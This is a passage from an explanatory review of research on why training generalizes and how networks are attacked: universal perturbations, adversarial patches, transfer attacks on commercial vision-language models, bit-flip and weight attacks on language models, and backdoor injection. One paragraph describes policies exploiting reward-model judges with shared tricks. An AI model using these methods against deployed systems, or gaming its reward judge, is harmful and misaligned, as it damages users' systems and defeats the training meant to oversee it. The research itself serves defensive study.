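The weights therefore move twice as far in the direction that helps both examples. With a thousand examples, the weights move a thousand times as far in a direction that helps all of them as in one that helps only a single example, and changes that would move the weights in opposite directions partly cancel.

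Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the consequences with a linear model and five examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all five share a sixth. Training uses four of the examples, so the average gradient is four times as large for the shared feature's weight as for the weight of any feature unique to one training example. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of those four individual features. The model's output for the fifth example is then 80% of the correct value, even though that example's own feature never appeared in training. A weight of 1 on each individual feature and 0 on the shared one would have fitted the four training examples equally well, but the output for the fifth would have been zero. Gradient descent reaches that solution only if the shared feature is missing from the data.

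To look for the same effect in real networks, they measured the coherence of the gradients of m examples:

m × (squared length of the average gradient) / (average squared length of the individual gradients)

Coherence is 1 if the examples' gradients are all perpendicular and m, the number of examples, if they are identical. It can be read as the number of examples, including itself, that a typical example helps in one step. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that ResNet-50's coherence on 50,000 ImageNet images peaked at about 40 and stayed near 20 during most of the learning. When they trained the network on noise images, coherence usually stayed below 5. Images that the network reliably learned early had more coherent gradients than those it learned late.

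Forty out of 50,000 is a small overlap, equivalent to an average cosine similarity of less than 0.001 if all the gradients had the same length (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Two typical photographs therefore barely affect each other, and the shared direction becomes strong only because so many examples contribute to it.

### Removing the weak directions

If gradient directions that few examples share cause memorization, removing them should prevent it. Chatterjee tested this on handwritten digits with some of the labels scrambled. For each weight, he clipped the highest and lowest gradients in every batch of 100 examples. When he clipped at least the two highest and two lowest, the network's training accuracy never rose above the share of labels still correct.

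Chatterjee and Zielinski scaled up the test by computing the gradient on three small batches and using the median for each weight instead of the average. A weight change that would help only one of the three batches then has little effect. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with half of the images replaced by noise. With the average, the network learned the photographs and the noise almost equally well. With the median, it learned the photographs but not the noise, and it learned nothing when all the images were noise.

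This is good evidence that memorization depends on weak directions, because the two runs differed only in how they combined the gradients. It explains less about ordinary training, because on unaltered ImageNet, using the median reduced the gap between training and test accuracy only from 47 to 43 percentage points. Most of that gap has some other cause or comes from directions that the median does not remove.

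Coherence is also an imperfect measure. On AlexNet, an older image network, coherence reached 40 even for noise images. Chatterjee and Zielinski had to examine individual layers to reconcile this with their explanation. They traced the high coherence to the later layers and found that gradients in the first layer were still almost perpendicular. They also describe their mathematical bound on the gap between training and test loss as extremely loose. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes an earlier paper of theirs, in which they call the connection between aligned gradients and generalization "complicated".

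A more basic objection is that gradient descent may not be needed to avoid strange solutions. Madhow and Wang study a learner that picks weights at random from all those that fit the training data. They prove that if a small network can explain the data, a large network chosen this way also does well on new examples, given enough data. This is because the large network has an enormous number of weight settings that reproduce the small one, more than the number that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but the result suggests that a network's architecture may already make strange solutions rare.

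It is unclear how far this carries over to real networks. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied random guessing in matrix factorization, a simplified model that theorists often use in place of a network. They proved that random guessing gets worse as the model becomes wider, until gradient descent is better, but improves as the model becomes deeper.

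Both explanations concern accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data. A network can classify such examples almost perfectly and still fail on the inputs that an attacker would search for, as Gilmer and colleagues showed with networks they trained on spheres.

### When examples interfere

Changing the weights for one input can also make the outputs on others worse. Mircea and colleagues found that progress in language models slows abruptly early in training because changes that lower the loss on some examples increasingly raise it on others. They added up the changes in loss on individual tokens and measured what share canceled out. During the slowdown, this share rose from about 50% to 95%, which by itself cuts overall progress to a tenth. The average size of the individual changes fell by only a third. Larger models had less cancellation, perhaps because having more weights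 provides more ways to lower the loss on many examples at once.

Even different wordings of the same prompt produce conflicting gradients. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients from differently worded prompt templates in two Llama models and found an average cosine similarity of 0.54. The templates pushed 57% of the trainable weights in opposite directions in the model with about 1 billion weights, and 64% in the one with 8 billion. But averaging the gradients canceled only 18% to 20% of their total size, so most of the conflict seems to have been in weights with small gradients. The conflict was greatest in the first layers, which fits the idea that later layers depend less on exact wording.

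Some side effects are the opposite of what the trainer wants. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. It can make the preferred response less likely too, which Ren calls the "squeezing effect". *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the training steps that lower the rejected response's probability. Because the model uses the same weights for every response, it is hard to change one answer without changing others, and the others may get worse.

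### Directions that training never changes

Training also leaves some properties of a network untouched, and an input attack can exploit them. As in the linear example, the gradient for the weights of a first-layer unit is the training input x times some number, so each step adds a multiple of x to those weights. After any amount of training on the examples x₁ to x_N,

final weights = starting weights + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_N x_N

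where the c's are numbers that depend on the training. Now consider a direction v that is perpendicular to every training input. The inner product of v with each example is zero, so the weights have exactly the same component along v at the end as at the start. If a corner pixel is blank in every training image, for example, each unit's weight for that pixel keeps its random starting value. The weight never affects the training loss, but an attacker can color in the pixel. The argument applies to plain gradient descent in any network whose first-layer units each see the whole input, as long as nothing else shrinks the weights.

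Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned this observation into a proof that attacks exist. They consider inputs with d values that all lie in a flat subspace, leaving ℓ directions that the data never use. The network has m ReLU units with random starting weights of the usual size, and training adjusts only the first layer. For any input in the subspace that activates k of the units, the slope of the output in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

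√(kℓ / (2md))

If half the units are active and the data use half the directions, this is about 0.35 regardless of d. The output on the examples closest to the boundary grows very slowly with d, because training nearly stops once the network classifies everything correctly by a comfortable margin. A change that is short compared with the input should therefore be enough to reverse the answer, as in the random networks described earlier.

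Melamed and colleagues also construct the attack, because units can switch on or off along the way, so a steep slope does not guarantee that the answer will reverse. To reverse a positive answer, they take the part of each unit's weights that lies in the unused directions, add these parts for the units that lower the output, and subtract them for the units that raise it. Training did not change these parts, so they are still random and almost perpendicular to one another. Moving along the combined direction therefore increases the input to every unit that lowers the output and to none that raises it. The same direction works for every input with a positive answer, and its reverse works for negative ones, so this is a universal perturbation, although the length needed varies.

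The proof needs far more unused directions than units. With 10 units and d at 10,000, it needs about 4,000 unused directions. Its constants are loose, so it shows how the length of the attack grows with d but does not predict the length for a particular network. It allows any number of training examples and covers new inputs from the subspace as well as the training data, unlike the theorem of Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir on nearly perpendicular training examples.

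A network can have such slopes even if its accuracy is perfect. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) constructs a task on which a trained network makes no test errors, yet for half of the inputs its gradient points straight out of the region where the data lie.

### Nearly unused directions and the choice of optimizer

Real images vary in almost every direction, but only very slightly in most of them. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 of 784 do so for handwritten digits. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) shows that in a linear model, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's error in a given direction by 1 − ησ², where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of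 the data in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a variance of 1, the error practically disappears within 100 steps. With a variance of 0.0001, 90% of it remains after 10,000 steps.

Ma and colleagues also found that removing more than half of the waves that make up each training image, either the weakest or the highest-frequency ones, barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images. Since these waves contribute little to accuracy, training does little to control how the network responds to them.

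How a weight update affects other inputs depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam and RMSProp take relatively larger steps for weights whose gradients have been small. In the extreme case, every weight moves by the same amount and only the sign of its gradient matters, as in the fast gradient sign method for inputs. Such steps do not stay within the directions of the training data. If every training input is a multiple of (3, 1), the gradient is too, but the sign step is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Part of this step lies along (1, −3), which is perpendicular to every training input. That part has no effect on the training loss, so later training cannot correct it.

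On seven image datasets, Ma and colleagues compared networks trained with Adam or RMSProp with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches. All three methods produced about the same accuracy on unaltered images. When accuracy was averaged over random noise and attacks under two norms, stochastic gradient descent beat Adam on every dataset, by between 3.5 and 16.4 percentage points. Noise made of the broadest waves lowered accuracy about equally for all the networks, but noise made of finer waves lowered it much more for those trained with Adam or RMSProp. This would be expected if the difference comes from patterns that training hardly uses.

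The theory behind this explanation covers only a linear model with three inputs, where sign steps gave a worst-case loss about 15% higher in a test run. To extend it to deep networks, Ma and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how strongly each network can react to a change in its input. The limit was lowest for stochastic gradient descent on every dataset, but it is a rough guide to robustness. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, stochastic gradient descent had a limit of 40 and an average accuracy under noise and attack of 56%, while Adam had a limit of 42 and an accuracy of 45%. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds separate theoretical support by constructing an artificial problem on which ordinary gradient descent finds a more robust solution than adaptive methods like Adam.

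Stochastic gradient descent does not change the leftover weights. Melamed and colleagues analyze two ways to make them smaller, starting training with smaller random weights and adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty shrinks unused weights by a fixed percentage at every step. If each step removes 0.01% of an unused weight, less than 1% of it is left after 50,000 steps.

Researchers trained three-layer networks, some of them on digits projected onto 32 directions, after dividing the first layer's starting weights by increasingly large factors. Attacks in directions the data doesn't use then needed larger changes to the input to succeed, and so did attacks that could use any direction. Attacks that stayed within the data's own directions remained almost as easy as before, because they don't depend on weights left over from the start of training.

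## What happens when one perturbation must work on many inputs?

Input attacks might find errors so easily because each one usually has to work on only one image, whereas weight training has to work for every example. Universal perturbations test this explanation, because they are input attacks in which one change has to work on many images. If this requirement were enough to prevent exploits, universal perturbations would fail or would have to be large enough to hide the picture.

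### The objective and the algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v, no larger than a budget ε, that makes an image network change its label for most photographs. Written like the earlier problems, the objective is roughly

maximize over v: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + v; w), yᵢ), where the size of v is at most ε

This is the usual attack objective, but averaged over N examples like a training loss. Their algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through the images one at a time:

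1. Add v to the image. If the label has changed, move on to the next image.
2. If it hasn't, find the smallest extra change that pushes the altered image across the boundary to another label.
3. Add that extra change to v, and pull v back to the edge of the budget if it has become too large.
4. Keep passing through the images until v changes the labels of a chosen share of them.

The second step uses a single-image attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in *DeepFool*. The attack treats the network as linear near the current point, moves the input the shortest distance to the decision boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from the new point. It usually needs fewer than three iterations.

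Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbation v from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It has about 15 adjustable pixel values per photograph, while ResNet-50 has 20 weights per training image, so by this count the attacker has no more freedom than the trainer.

### Fooling rates and sizes

They then added v to 50,000 photographs that the algorithm had not used. With changes of up to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, v changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on which of six networks they attacked. These rates were within about two percentage points of those on the photographs used to compute v. For one of the networks, GoogLeNet, 500 photographs were enough to compute a perturbation that changed more than 30% of labels, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no example among them. Perturbations computed for one network also changed 39% to 74% of the labels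 on the other five.

With a Euclidean budget of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, the rates were 82.0% to 90.3%. *DeepFool* gives the average size of the smallest single-image changes for two of the same networks, which allows a comparison:

| Change | Approximate Euclidean length | Share of the image's length | Typical change per color value (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to one image, GoogLeNet | 95 | 0.19% | 0.2 |
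| Smallest change to one image, CaffeNet | 135 | 0.27% | 0.3 |
| Universal perturbation | 2,000 | 4% | 5 |
| Random noise that would fool most images (estimate) | 20,000 | 40% | 50 |

The universal perturbation is about 15 times as long as the single-image change for CaffeNet and 21 times as long for GoogLeNet. These ratios are rough because the algorithm stops at the first universal perturbation that works well enough. A shorter one may exist, but the one it finds also leaves 14% to 18% of the labels on these two networks unchanged. Random noise of length 2,000 changes only 10% of labels.

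Retraining made the network only a little more resistant to universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network further on photographs altered with universal perturbations from a pool of ten. A newly computed perturbation then changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. After a second round of training the figure was 80.0%, and further rounds did no better than the first. A network has many different universal perturbations, so learning to resist some of them leaves it vulnerable to others.

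### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch has to work under even more conditions. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that makes a network report a chosen object wherever someone places it. The patch p replaces part of the picture, with no limit on how much it changes the pixels it covers:

maximize over p: average over images, positions and transformations of log P(target label | picture with the patch)

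The transformations rotate and resize the patch. In one demonstration, a network labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch also on the table, it labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 photographs, at random positions. A patch that works reliably on any scene has to be much larger than a change made for one image. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fools a network on most CIFAR-10 photographs by changing one pixel in 1,024, though in that attack any wrong answer counts as a success and the pixel can differ for each photograph. The patches were still far more effective than a picture of a real toaster. On a phone app they had not designed the patch to fool, the patch worked only sometimes, and only when it filled a significant part of the image.

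"Adversarial Patch" suggests that patches exploit the way classification tasks are set up. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so a network learns to pick out the most prominent object, and a patch can be more prominent than any real object. The paper predicts that a network that labels every object separately would label the patch a toaster and still find the banana, but it does not test this.

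### Shared directions

In a linear network, every perturbation is universal to some extent. The attack on the three-input network added (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and lowered the cat's output by 0.6. The same change lowers the output for every other input by 0.6, so the network labels every cat with an output below 0.6 as a dog. To make the network label dogs as cats, the attacker reverses the signs.

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, and the smallest change that pushes an image across it differs from image to image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these changes for many photographs and found that most lie close to a small set of shared directions. A random vector of norm 2,000 built from the 100 most important directions changed the network's label for nearly 38% of images, compared with 10% for ordinary noise.

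Their follow-up, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), turns this into a theorem. If the boundary is flat near each image and the shortest changes that cross it lie almost entirely in m directions, then some shared change, added or subtracted, makes the network misclassify most images. The length of this change is proportional to √m times the single-image distance. For random noise the factor is √d. In deep networks m is fairly large, so the theorem's bound on length is much larger than the lengths of the perturbations attackers find.

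Curvature accounts for more of the effect. Suppose an image is 1 unit from a flat boundary. A step parallel to the boundary never crosses it. Now suppose the boundary bends around the image like a circle of radius 50. The image is 49 units from the center, so a step in the same direction as before reaches the boundary after √(50² − 49²), or about 10 units. If the boundary bends like this along the same direction for most images, one step of moderate length in that direction takes most of them across.

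The 2017 analysis averaged the decision boundary's curvature around 100 images to find the most curved directions in a small CIFAR-10 network. Random vectors built from these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images and were a fifth as long as ordinary noise would have to be. The earlier algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do as well. Vectors built only from the shortest changes that alter individual images' labels could not match this rate. Strongly curved directions are rare, and the boundary is almost flat along a random direction.

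### Features of another class

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify. This could explain what a universal perturbation contains, which the geometry does not. Consistent with this view, *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that an undefended network gives nearly all perturbed ImageNet photographs the same wrong label, even when the attack does not target a specific label.

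*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared a network's scores for all 1,000 classes on a photograph, on a perturbation alone, and on the two added together. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph. With a perturbation made for that photograph alone, the scores for the sum followed the photograph instead. A universal perturbation therefore acts as a feature by itself, while the effect of a single-image perturbation depends on how it combines with one picture. Zhang and colleagues could also compute universal perturbations using unrelated pictures as backgrounds.

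In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used projected gradient descent to make both universal and single-image perturbations, which isolated the effect of sharing one perturbation across many images. When magnified, the universal perturbations contained recognizable parts of the target class, such as birds and the heads of dogs, and these parts had the most influence on the network. The single-image perturbations were unrecognizable. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, while single-image perturbations lost all of theirs after a shift of more than eight pixels.

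A new network learned less from universal perturbations than from single-image ones. Park and colleagues repeated the relabeling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. A network trained on single-image perturbations classified 74.5% of clean photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 34.3% when 16 images shared each perturbation and to 19.1% when 256 did, while guessing would score 10%. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks. Accuracy may have fallen partly because sharing leaves the new network fewer different perturbations to learn from.

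### Vision-language models

Recent work attacks models that answer questions about pictures, many of which process images with CLIP or a similar network. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed one perturbation using 64 public CLIP networks and tested it on nine others. It changed pixel values by at most 12 on the 0-to-255 scale. Averaged over eight sets of photographs, it removed 75.6% of the networks' accuracy. It also lowered the quality scores of image captions from four vision-language models by 25% to 64%. The perturbations looked like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering, and the patterns became clearer as the attacks became more successful. The CLIP networks associated them with unrelated things such as cheese, so a network may not classify a recognizable pattern as people would.

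Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. One perturbation, with changes of up to 16, had to make a commercial model describe any photograph as if it showed a chosen target image. They had no access to the models' weights and relied on transfer from public networks. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

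| Photographs used to compute the perturbation | Success on those photographs | Success on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% |

Perturbations optimized on 20 photographs succeeded on new ones 56.7% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% against Claude. The standard for success was loose, since the model's description of the altered photograph only had to be somewhat similar to its description of the target image. In a stricter test on GPT-4o, 9.9% of the descriptions of new photographs matched all three of the target's keywords. *LAMP* (2026) extends universal attacks to models that take several images at once.

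### The price of sharing

Lu and colleagues' results also show fairly directly how sharing one perturbation among many images changes an attack's success. The strongest single-image attack they tested succeeded against GPT-4o on 93.0% of the photographs its perturbations were made for, but on only 3.3% of new ones. When they adapted the same attack to share one perturbation among 20 photographs, success fell to 66.7% on those photographs and rose to 38.0% on new ones.

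Optimizing one perturbation across many inputs involves the same tradeoff as training weights, because averaging over examples favors what they share. Chatterjee uses this effect to explain why networks generalize. In weight training, the shared part is usually a useful pattern because the objective rewards right answers, but an attack's objective rewards errors, so averaging produces an error that works on more inputs.

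A perturbation that must work on many inputs has to be larger or more visible, but this gives only limited protection. A universal perturbation is more than ten times as large as a single-image change, yet people still barely notice it in a photograph. A patch is easy to see, but it may pass for an ordinary sticker, and its visibility doesn't matter if nobody is watching the system. An attacker can also avoid part of the increase in size or visibility by training a network to generate a separate perturbation for each image.

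Having to score well on many prompts therefore does little to stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. It rules out tricks that work on only one prompt but favors those that work on most, such as a short output that fools a judge whatever the question. Policy training also has no hard limit on how far the policy's outputs may change, so needing a larger change would not prevent a shared exploit.

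## Can an attacker find equally small and damaging changes to the weights?

Input attacks and weight training optimize different variables for different objectives. Researchers have separated these two differences by optimizing the weights for an attacker's objective. If no small change to the weights could do serious harm, that alone would explain why training finds extreme exploits less readily than input attacks do.

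The attacker leaves the examples as they are and looks for a change v to the weights:

maximize over v: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w + v), yᵢ), where v must stay within a budget

An attacker who changes the weights solves the training problem in reverse, raising the loss instead of lowering it, with a limit on the size of the change. In the earlier network with three inputs, lowering every weight by 0.1 reduces the first cat's output from 0.5 to 0.25, less than half the effect of the input attack. The same change moves the dog's output from −1.1 to −1.13, so the network classifies the dog correctly by a slightly larger margin. Because all inputs share the weights, the attacker needs a change that worsens the outputs for many inputs at once.

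### Chosen and random changes

Sun, Zhang and colleagues looked for small, damaging changes to the weights of trained networks in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They moved every weight by the same amount, either in random directions or in the directions that raise the loss, as the fast gradient sign method does with pixels. The table gives the accuracy of two image classifiers after one such change.

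| Change to each weight | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, gradient | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | Unchanged | 62.2% | Unchanged | 93.3% |
| 0.001 | Unchanged | 22.2% | Unchanged | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |

The last gradient results, 0.1% and 10.0%, match the accuracy expected from random guessing. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues also reduced accuracy to 0.1% by moving only the 100 weights with the steepest slopes by 1 each. Moving 100 random weights by the same amount had no effect.

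The effects of a random change to the weights mostly cancel out, as they do for random noise on an image. The ImageNet classifier, ResNet-34, has about 21.8 million weights. If the loss is roughly linear, a random change typically has about 1/4,700 of the effect of a gradient step of the same Euclidean length, which is one over the square root of the number of weights. A network can therefore withstand almost all small changes to its weights even if some changes of the same size would be disastrous.

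Some networks were less fragile. A translation model lost 1.7 of its 35.3 points on a standard quality score when every weight moved by 0.001 along the gradient, though a change of 0.01 ruined it. An older type of language model got only slightly worse even at 0.01.

### Weight attacks inside training

A trainer can use the same attack to make a network sturdier. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, added it to adversarial training, so that the network faces altered images and altered weights at the same time:

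minimize over w: maximum over v of [ average over examples of the maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ; w + v), y) ]

Each layer has its own limit on the size of v, equal to a fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights. An absolute limit would mean little, because multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

For each batch, the trainer first attacks the images with projected gradient descent. It then changes the weights by one step, v, that raises the average loss on those images. The trainer computes the usual training gradient at the altered weights, applies it, and removes v before the next batch. Taking 5 or 10 steps on the weights instead of one made almost no difference to the result.

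In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a chosen weight change of only 0.5% of each layer's length (γ = 0.005) clearly raised the loss under attack. Random changes had an obvious effect only when they were as long as the weights (γ = 1). The smallest changes that fooled a network on one photograph were 0.2% to 0.3% of the image's length, and universal perturbations were about 4%. The relative sizes of weight attacks and input attacks are therefore in the same range, although these figures do not measure equal amounts of harm.

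Training with the inner step raised the network's best accuracy under attack from 52.8% to 55.4%. The gain was larger at the end of training, from 44.4% to 54.7%, because ordinary adversarial training had begun to overfit. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the method's gains mainly to reduced overfitting. It also found that large weight changes make a network less robust to input attacks, perhaps because resisting the weight changes uses up capacity.

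Sharpness-aware minimization applies the idea to unaltered images. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, train a network to have a low loss throughout a small neighborhood of its weights:

minimize over w: maximum over v of length at most ρ of L(w + v)

The inner step moves the weights w a distance ρ along the gradient, v = ρ · g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. The trainer then computes the gradient at w + v and uses it to update the original weights. Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.10 that rises to 2 within distance ρ, and another has a loss of 0.15 that rises only to 0.2. The first setting is better by the objective of ordinary training, but the second is better by that of sharpness-aware minimization.

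With ρ = 0.05 as a good default, the method reduced error rates on new images from 3.5% to 2.7% for one network on CIFAR-10 and from 19.7% to 14.6% for another on CIFAR-100. Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training twice as many passes through the data because each step of their method needs two gradients. The improvement suggests that ordinary training often settles near steep slopes in the loss, which do not affect it unless it steps onto them.

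### Bit-flip attacks

A change can also be small in the sense that it alters very few weights, though it may alter each of them a lot. Computers store weights as bits, and a program can sometimes flip bits it has no permission to change by reading nearby memory cells so often that electrical interference disturbs them. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, asked how many flips it takes to ruin an image classifier with 8-bit integer weights.

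The effect of a flip depends on the bit's place value. Flipping the lowest bit changes the stored integer by 1, while flipping the sign bit changes it by 128, for example from 5 to −123. Since the largest weight in a layer corresponds to 127, one flip can turn a minor weight into one of the largest in magnitude. The gradient for a bit is the weight's gradient times the bit's place value, so ranking bits by gradient favors high-value bits in weights the loss is sensitive to. The attack tests the top-ranked bit of each layer, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and repeats.

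| Network | Bits that store the weights | Chosen flips (median) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 17 | 56.1% | Below 0.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 13 | 69.5% | Below 0.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 11 | 73.1% | Below 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 11 | 75.8% | Below 0.2% |

Flipping 100 random bits in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but this tolerance depends on storing the weights as integers. In the floating-point version, flipping the top exponent bit of a single random weight was enough to break the network, because that flip can make the weight enormous.

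Rakin and colleagues also tried to train a network to withstand the attack by including one bit flip in each batch. This didn't help, and they suggest that with 93 million bits to choose from, some vulnerable ones always remain.

Input attacks can reduce accuracy to 0%, but these weight attacks reduced it only to the level of random guessing. An input attack finds a separate change for each image, while a weight attack has to find one set of changes that makes the network mislabel every image. To score 0%, the altered network would still have to recognize each image well enough to avoid the right answer, and a few crude flips destroy that ability.

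### Single critical weights in language models

Some language models depend heavily on individual weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on Wikipedia text. Setting 7,000 other large weights to zero, including some larger than the critical one, lowered average accuracy only to 69.2%.

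The critical weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large signal and produces an enormous one. Connections that skip over layers then carry this signal unchanged through the rest of the network. Removing the weight shifts the model's predictions toward common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model put 81% on "cold", while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the large signal but not the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

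Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag confirmed the collapse in five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), using the positions that Yu and colleagues published. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights from the same type of layer and saw no effect. Those models may still have critical weights, because Yu and colleagues identified critical weights by the signals these weights produce, not by their size.

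A good setting of the weights can still lie close to the damaged one. *Superweight Surgery* describes an experiment on OLMo-1B in which training a small patch recovered about 93% of the performance lost by deleting one weight. The patch compensated for the missing weight rather than simply restoring it.

### Hardware faults in large models

Attackers also need very few flips to damage newer language models. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) summarizes earlier attacks in which three flips made a language model malfunction and a single flip severely damaged Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion weights.

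Vulnerability varies greatly between models. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) took 64 promising bits from each of five selection methods and flipped them one at a time. The table shows the results for one of the stronger methods, an evolutionary search.

| Model | Flips that raised perplexity above 1,000 | Flips that removed at least half of test accuracy |
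|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 of 64 | 62 of 64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Llama's single case in the last column is misleading. The intact model scored 47% on a test with four answer choices, so a damaged model that only guessed would score about 25% and still keep more than half of its accuracy. Gemma was much more resistant, but the 2019 gradient ranking found three bits that each removed at least half of its accuracy. Two of the selection methods used no text. Across the three models, one of these methods found only one bit that removed at least half of a model's accuracy, but the other found 12 such bits in Mistral.

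Flips that damaged Llama and Mistral usually also damaged models built on them to answer questions about pictures, even though further training had changed the weights. Some flips made a model give the same output, such as a blank line, to most questions.

Accidental faults more closely resemble random changes. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected random memory faults into a Phi language model and measured an average accuracy of 64.0% after one flip and 61.9% after two flips in the same weight, though these averages can hide rare, severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits of OPT-125M, a small language model. Some trials ended in collapse, and in some of these, one flip alone was enough to reproduce it. Random search can therefore find extreme weight changes, but much less efficiently than the gradient.

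### Changing one behavior and keeping the rest

Wrecking a network is easier than making it do one chosen thing wrong, because a vast number of weight changes can do damage, while a targeted attack must also preserve all the network's other answers. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) notes that earlier methods for misclassifying several chosen images could require many weight changes or cause a sharp drop in accuracy on other images.

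Causing one specific error in the same network, ResNet-18, took about twice as many bit flips as ruining it completely. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) flipped 27 bits to make it label every ImageNet photograph of a hen as a goose. Overall accuracy fell to 59.4%, about ten percentage points below normal. Hens are one of 1,000 classes, so getting all of them wrong accounts for about 0.1 points of the loss, and the rest is damage to other classes that the attack was supposed to avoid.

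With more freedom, an attacker can preserve nearly everything. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular mark on the input. Their mark was a black square, five pixels wide, in the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the network had to label any marked photograph "dog". The objective had two parts:

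minimize over v: loss for "dog" on marked images + λ · loss for the original answers on unmarked images

The attack followed the gradient through the whole training set and pulled any weight that exceeded the budget back to its edge. The results for ResNet-56 show the effect of a tight budget.

| Largest change to any weight | Euclidean change, relative to the weights | Accuracy on unmarked images | Marked images labeled "dog" |
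|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 93.3% | About 10% (guessing) |
| 0.002 | 2.9% | 89.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.005 | 5.7% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 92.2% | 99.99% |
| No limit | 13.0% | 92.9% | 99.99% |

At the smallest budget, the backdoor was unreliable and ordinary accuracy fell most. A larger budget improved both. By contrast, Sun and colleagues reduced their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 36% with one gradient step of 0.001 per weight. That is a fifth of the change that gave a nearly perfect backdoor here, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the two networks differ.

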